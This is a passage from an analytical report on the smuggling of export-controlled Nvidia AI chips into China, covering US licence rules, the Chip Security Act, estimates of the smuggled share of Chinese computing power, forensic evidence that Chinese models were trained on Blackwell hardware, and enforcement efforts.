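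That requirement targets the right kind of buyer, since Megaspeed and Company-1 both presented themselves as cloud providers. Company-1's replicas could not have run any software. The requirement doesn't cover distributors, ordinary companies or exporters in California who lie about their customers. Nvidia describes the software as a tool for customers to verify their own products, so the requirement's effectiveness depends largely on what happens when a customer stops reporting.

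### The licence rule and the Chip Security Act

The BIS rule of November 2026 should produce some data as a by-product. Sellers to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil must now apply for a licence, or report the sale if the buyer is American-owned. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule also covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

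McGuire supports the rule but expects it to push smuggling to other countries, such as Nepal or Bhutan. BIS anticipates some of this and says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or blacklistings. If McGuire is right, licence data from the listed countries would show the trade shrinking as it moved to countries the data don't cover.

Congress is closer than ever to requiring location or inventory checks on advanced chips sent abroad. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to impose them. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last committee leader whose consent the act needed, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (2026). Both chambers still have to pass that bill and the president has to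 sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

The chip industry's main objection has been feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private technical talks, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's decision to impose Fleet Intelligence on its own customers two weeks later weakens the association's objection.

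Other critics think the bill is too weak. It lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including on-site audits, company declarations and pings. Pings are the hardest to evade, and in September Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that they are also the cheapest, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). If the department settles for audits, enforcement may look much like today's end-use checks. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee text requires only "periodic" audits, whereas nuclear inspectors insist on short notice. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case took time to set up, which supports the argument for short notice.

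Tracking would also not disable a chip found in Shenzhen. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year requiring advanced processors to verify a licence before they could connect.

Under the March text, the Commerce Department has up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, which applies to chips that are exported or transferred. It can't be enforced on chips that reached China in 2024 and 2025, because nobody there has a reason to install the software or respond to a ping.

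## How much of China's AI computing power was smuggled, and is it in use?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. That is roughly a third of the AI computing power in China and about 3% of the global total, comparable to what the American developer xAI had at the time. Other estimates of the smuggled share of China's computing power go as low as 6%, mainly because they cover a different year, use a different unit or divide by a different total.

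### Shares of what?

ChinaTalk gives the fullest breakdown, for the end of 2025. The last two columns of the table are worked out from its medians.

| Source of computing power | H100e | 90% interval | Share of everything | Share of chips inside China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought lawfully from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% | 25% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million | 16% | 25% |
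| Chinese-made | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% | 50% |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% | |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | | |

Whether to count rented computing power depends on what is being measured. An estimate of what Chinese developers can use today should include it. But Washington can cut off access to rented chips in places like Johor, as its November 2026 rule tries to do, while it can't do the same to servers in China.

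Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, separately estimated the total from the computing power Chinese models would need for training and serving users. He also got about 2.8 million H100e. This is weak evidence of how much was smuggled, because the total with no smuggled chips would still be 2.4 million, well inside the interval.

The Chinese-made row is better documented than the smuggled and rented ones because many of its numbers come from company reports, but it may overstate the chips' computing power. Huawei's Ascend processors make up more than three quarters of it, and ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips deliver their rated speed. If they don't, the smuggled share is higher than 25%. Some of these chips also came from a different breach of US rules. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that China had illicitly made millions of chips at TSMC,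 the Taiwanese manufacturer. The breakdown doesn't separate them, so the share of China's computing power that depended on evading US controls is probably larger than the smuggled share.

### Why the published shares differ

Epoch AI's estimate of a third is higher than ChinaTalk's estimate of a quarter because Epoch AI estimates more smuggled computing power. It counts only about 25% more chips, but it assumes that a larger share of them were Blackwells. The table below uses the same denominators for both estimates, with ChinaTalk's figures for everything that wasn't smuggled.

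| Smuggled total (H100e) | Share of chips inside China | Share including rented computing | Share inside China if an H20 counts as one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (bottom of Epoch AI's interval) | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| 452,000 (ChinaTalk's median) | 25% | 16% | 15% |
| 660,000 (Epoch AI's median) | 33% | 22% | 20% |
| 1.6 million (top of Epoch AI's interval) | 54% | 40% | 38% |

The last column matters because H100e ignores the H20's fast memory, which is more important than arithmetic speed for running a finished model. The 1.5 million H20s that Chinese buyers acquired lawfully count as 224,000 H100e, but they could be equivalent to 1.5 million H100s for running models. Counting them that way cuts the smuggled share by about two fifths.

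Grunewald and Fist's report for CNAS (2025) has much lower median estimates for 2024, with smuggled chips providing 6% of China's capacity for running models and 10% of its capacity for training them. The share is lower for running models, as one would expect given the H20's strengths.

Most of the remaining gap arises because the estimates cover different years. In Grunewald and Fist's model, about 103,000 H100e were smuggled in 2024. If that was a tenth of the total, China had about 1 million H100e. ChinaTalk's count for a year later is 1.8 million. By these estimates, the total less than doubled during 2025, while the smuggled stock grew about fourfold.

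A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, where a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. An H100 reaches about one petaflop with 16-bit numbers, so if the speech used that format, the official total is about 1.6 million H100e. ChinaTalk's breakdown gives 1.36 million without the smuggled chips and 1.8 million with them. The official figure falls between the two, but it doesn't show how much was smuggled, because the uncertainty about Huawei's chips alone is bigger than the gap and Chinese officials may or may not count smuggled hardware.

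### Does the hardware work?

Nvidia won't repair smuggled machines, so it is unclear how many of them are usable in large clusters, according to ChinaTalk. Independent engineers repair some of them, including in shops that GamersNexus visited. Nobody seems to have published a failure rate for these chips.

Chip failures would have to be very common to change the totals much, because about three quarters of the smuggled computing power in Epoch AI's estimate arrived in 2025. If a tenth of the chips failed permanently each year, the working stock at the end of 2025 would be only about 7% smaller than the total smuggled by then. By the end of 2026, about 17% of that same total would be lost. Many of the lawfully bought A100s are older and would have lost a larger share, so failures might even raise the smuggled share of China's AI computing power.

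Prices also suggest that the machines work. Chinese buyers bid up servers sharply in 2026, even those with A100s from 2020. They would be unlikely to have done so if the hardware tended to break down and couldn't be fixed. Tom's Hardware reports that some buyers have resorted to converting gaming GPUs for AI work.

Building a large cluster is harder than keeping a single server running because the GPUs in a training run constantly exchange results, so a developer wants thousands of matching chips with fast links between them. Grunewald and Fist assume in their model that a typical vendor sells about 130 chips a month. At that rate, one dealer would need 16 months to supply the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek says it used to train its V3 model. But a large broker could deliver that many in one order. The broker William's deal for 2,400 H100s would have been enough, as would the 4,800 chips that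 another broker, Mike, described to The Information.

Scattered chips are still useful for running models, since one eight-GPU server can serve many users without being connected to other servers. Most of DeepSeek's output still came from Western hardware, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, though that hardware includes chips the company could have bought legally.

### The DeepSeek allegation

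DeepSeek is the best-known alleged user of smuggled chips. In December 2025 The Information reported that it was training its next model on 2,000 to 2,300 smuggled B100s and B200s, according to PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025). An Nvidia spokesperson called this kind of smuggling "far-fetched" and said Nvidia had seen no substantiation of it.

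PhoneArena writes that DeepSeek denied using Blackwells and said it was training on H800s and Huawei chips. But according to Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, the news agency AFP reported that DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment at the time.

A senior Trump administration official told Reuters on 23 February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances, according to The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained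 AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of American chips from the model. If DeepSeek tried, it missed one. In November 2026 Will DePue published a forensic analysis, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Developers fill a new model with random numbers before training it. The exact numbers depend on the hardware that generates them, and traces of them survive in the finished model. DePue looked for these traces in models that Chinese companies had released publicly, and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them.

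DeepSeek's V3 matched Hopper, but both versions of its V4, released in April 2026, matched Blackwell. Recent models from other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, also matched Blackwell. The matches were far too strong to be chance, and the method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

It identifies the chips that started the model, which probably also trained it, but it can't show where they were. A Chinese company could have rented them in Malaysia, where The Wall Street Journal has reported that about 36,000 Blackwells are being installed for ByteDance's use. ChinaTalk argues that the delay in communicating with distant data centres makes rented chips unsuitable for large training runs. This argument seems weak, because nearly all the communication in training happens between chips in the same building. A commenter on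 the ChinaTalk article suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were the bigger obstacle.

DePue's results make it hard to doubt that DeepSeek used Blackwells, but the claim that they were smuggled still depends on the unnamed official and The Information's unnamed sources. The smaller V4 model matches the B200s in The Information's account, but the larger one matches the GB200 or GB300, Blackwell versions that aren't in that account. DeepSeek may have used more than one source of chips.

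If the official is right about Inner Mongolia, smugglers can supply a working cluster of thousands of chips, and Nvidia's refusal to service the chips did not prevent a major training run.

### Who else has the chips?

DePue estimates that the training runs behind five of the Blackwell models each needed 500 to 3,000 GPUs. His best estimates total 6,600 to 9,250 chips, or roughly 16,000 to 23,000 H100e. Even if all of these chips had been smuggled, they would account for about 3% of Epoch AI's central estimate. The developers also need chips for experiments and for serving users, and Unemployment Labs puts their total spending on restricted GPUs in the billions of dollars. At its price of $70,000 per GPU, $2 billion would buy about 29,000 GPUs.

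The newest models DePue could analyze from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Hopper. This does not show whether the companies used smuggled chips, because the H800, which Chinese firms could buy until October 2023, leaves the same trace as the H100 and H200. Press reports have named Alibaba as a recipient of the diverted Supermicro servers. Alibaba denies this.

Two firms at the Shanghai data centre tied to Alice Huang also have Blackwell chips. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that one of their systems, the 72-chip rack, left Gigabyte in late 2025 as a sample for the Malaysian customer, under an agreement that barred resale to restricted destinations. Smaller deliveries to the same buyer followed.

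The other reported users include universities, military suppliers and the appliance maker that ordered William's servers. Reuters has identified $3.2 billion of Chinese AI projects built around restricted Nvidia processors, according to Thomas in *SemiAnalysis Suspects US Intelligence Role in Jensen Huang’s Exit*. At $35,000 each, that would buy about 91,000 chips, a fifth of Epoch AI's median of 466,000. But some of the money must pay for buildings and power, and some of the projects may not have their chips yet.

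Reporters and researchers can plausibly locate perhaps a quarter of the estimated stock. The rest may also be in use but hard to trace, because companies that admit to owning restricted chips risk American sanctions, and most Chinese firms don't publish models that researchers could examine.

### How many chips arrived in 2026?

Epoch AI used cases and dealers to estimate totals for 2024 and 2025, but no team has yet published a similar total for 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, assumes that smugglers will take 4% of the AI chips that American companies planned to make in 2026, or 276,000 units, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). That is almost exactly Epoch AI's chip count for 2025. If all were B200s, they would equal 690,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined.

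SemiAnalysis's 1.5-gigawatt figure may include some of the chips that arrived during the year. The firm says the Commerce Department reached a similar conclusion, but Thomas notes that the firm offered no evidence of this.

#### Enforcement

Epoch AI expected in April that the disruption of several large smuggling operations might reduce the flow. Since then, Malaysian customs has seized 102 servers in two operations. The 30 servers seized in October were worth about $12 million, and officials link the syndicate behind them to at least five cases, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. At eight GPUs each, the 102 servers held 816 chips, about one day's smuggling at the 2025 pace. Arrests and seizures probably reduce the flow more by deterring suppliers than by removing chips.

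According to an Axios report that Thomas summarises, President Trump approved stronger action against suspected smuggling at least three times in 2026, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick repeatedly delayed it. The Commerce Department disputes Axios's account of a White House meeting on the subject.

Brokers still claimed to have stock in the autumn. In October a Chinese reseller, Runli, advertised 80 B300 servers to Russian buyers and said they were in Malaysia, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*. Some of the chips that leak out of Southeast Asia may therefore not end up in China.

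Smugglers may also be turning to theft. 24 Chasa's *Чипове на Nvidia за $3 млн. стигат до Китай през подставени фирми* cites a New York Post report that cargo thefts in California rose from $277 million to $356 million in 2026, mainly because of stolen Nvidia hardware. China is the most likely destination, according to the newspaper. The whole increase equals the value of only about 2,300 GPUs at $35,000 each, so theft is still a minor source.

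The November rule could either reduce smuggling or increase it. It makes chips harder to buy in the main transit countries, but it also limits how much computing Chinese firms can rent there without a licence, to the equivalent of about 200 top Blackwells or 800 H100s. If Chinese firms replaced a tenth of ChinaTalk's 1.03 million rented H100e with smuggled chips, that would add about a fifth to Epoch AI's figure for the 2025 smuggling flow. McGuire expects them to rent in Northern Virginia instead, because the limit doesn't apply inside the United States. That would remove some of the demand for smuggled chips.

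#### Lawful chips and Beijing's limits

Lawful sales could shrink the black market more than arrests could. By January 2026 Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips*. Those orders represent more than four times the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in during 2025. Chinese officials then told customs agents to keep the chips out and told companies not to buy them unless necessary.

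*Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that the deliveries that began in August were small and tightly controlled. Roughly 600,000 H200s are reportedly in Hong Kong. Releasing them to the mainland would add nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates was smuggled through 2025, and would cut the smuggled share of chips inside China from a third to a quarter.

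Beijing's limits on H200 purchases probably help smugglers for now. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese authorities often ignore grey-market imports, so a company that can't get permission to buy an H200 can still try to get one from a grey-market dealer. Allowing more H200s in would reduce demand for smuggled H200s more than for smuggled Blackwells, which several leading developers now seem to train on.

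#### Huawei

Chinese companies are moving more of their spending to domestic suppliers, according to *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers* (Li, July 2026). Nvidia argues that Huawei's progress means Chinese buyers don't need to smuggle, according to Engadget. But by ChinaTalk's figures, Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 0.77 H100e of computing power, less than a third of a B200's. Using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, according to SemiAnalysis. CNAS counts 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025, only two of which were trained on Chinese chips.

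Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to Head Topics. That is too late to do much to reduce demand for smuggled chips in 2026.
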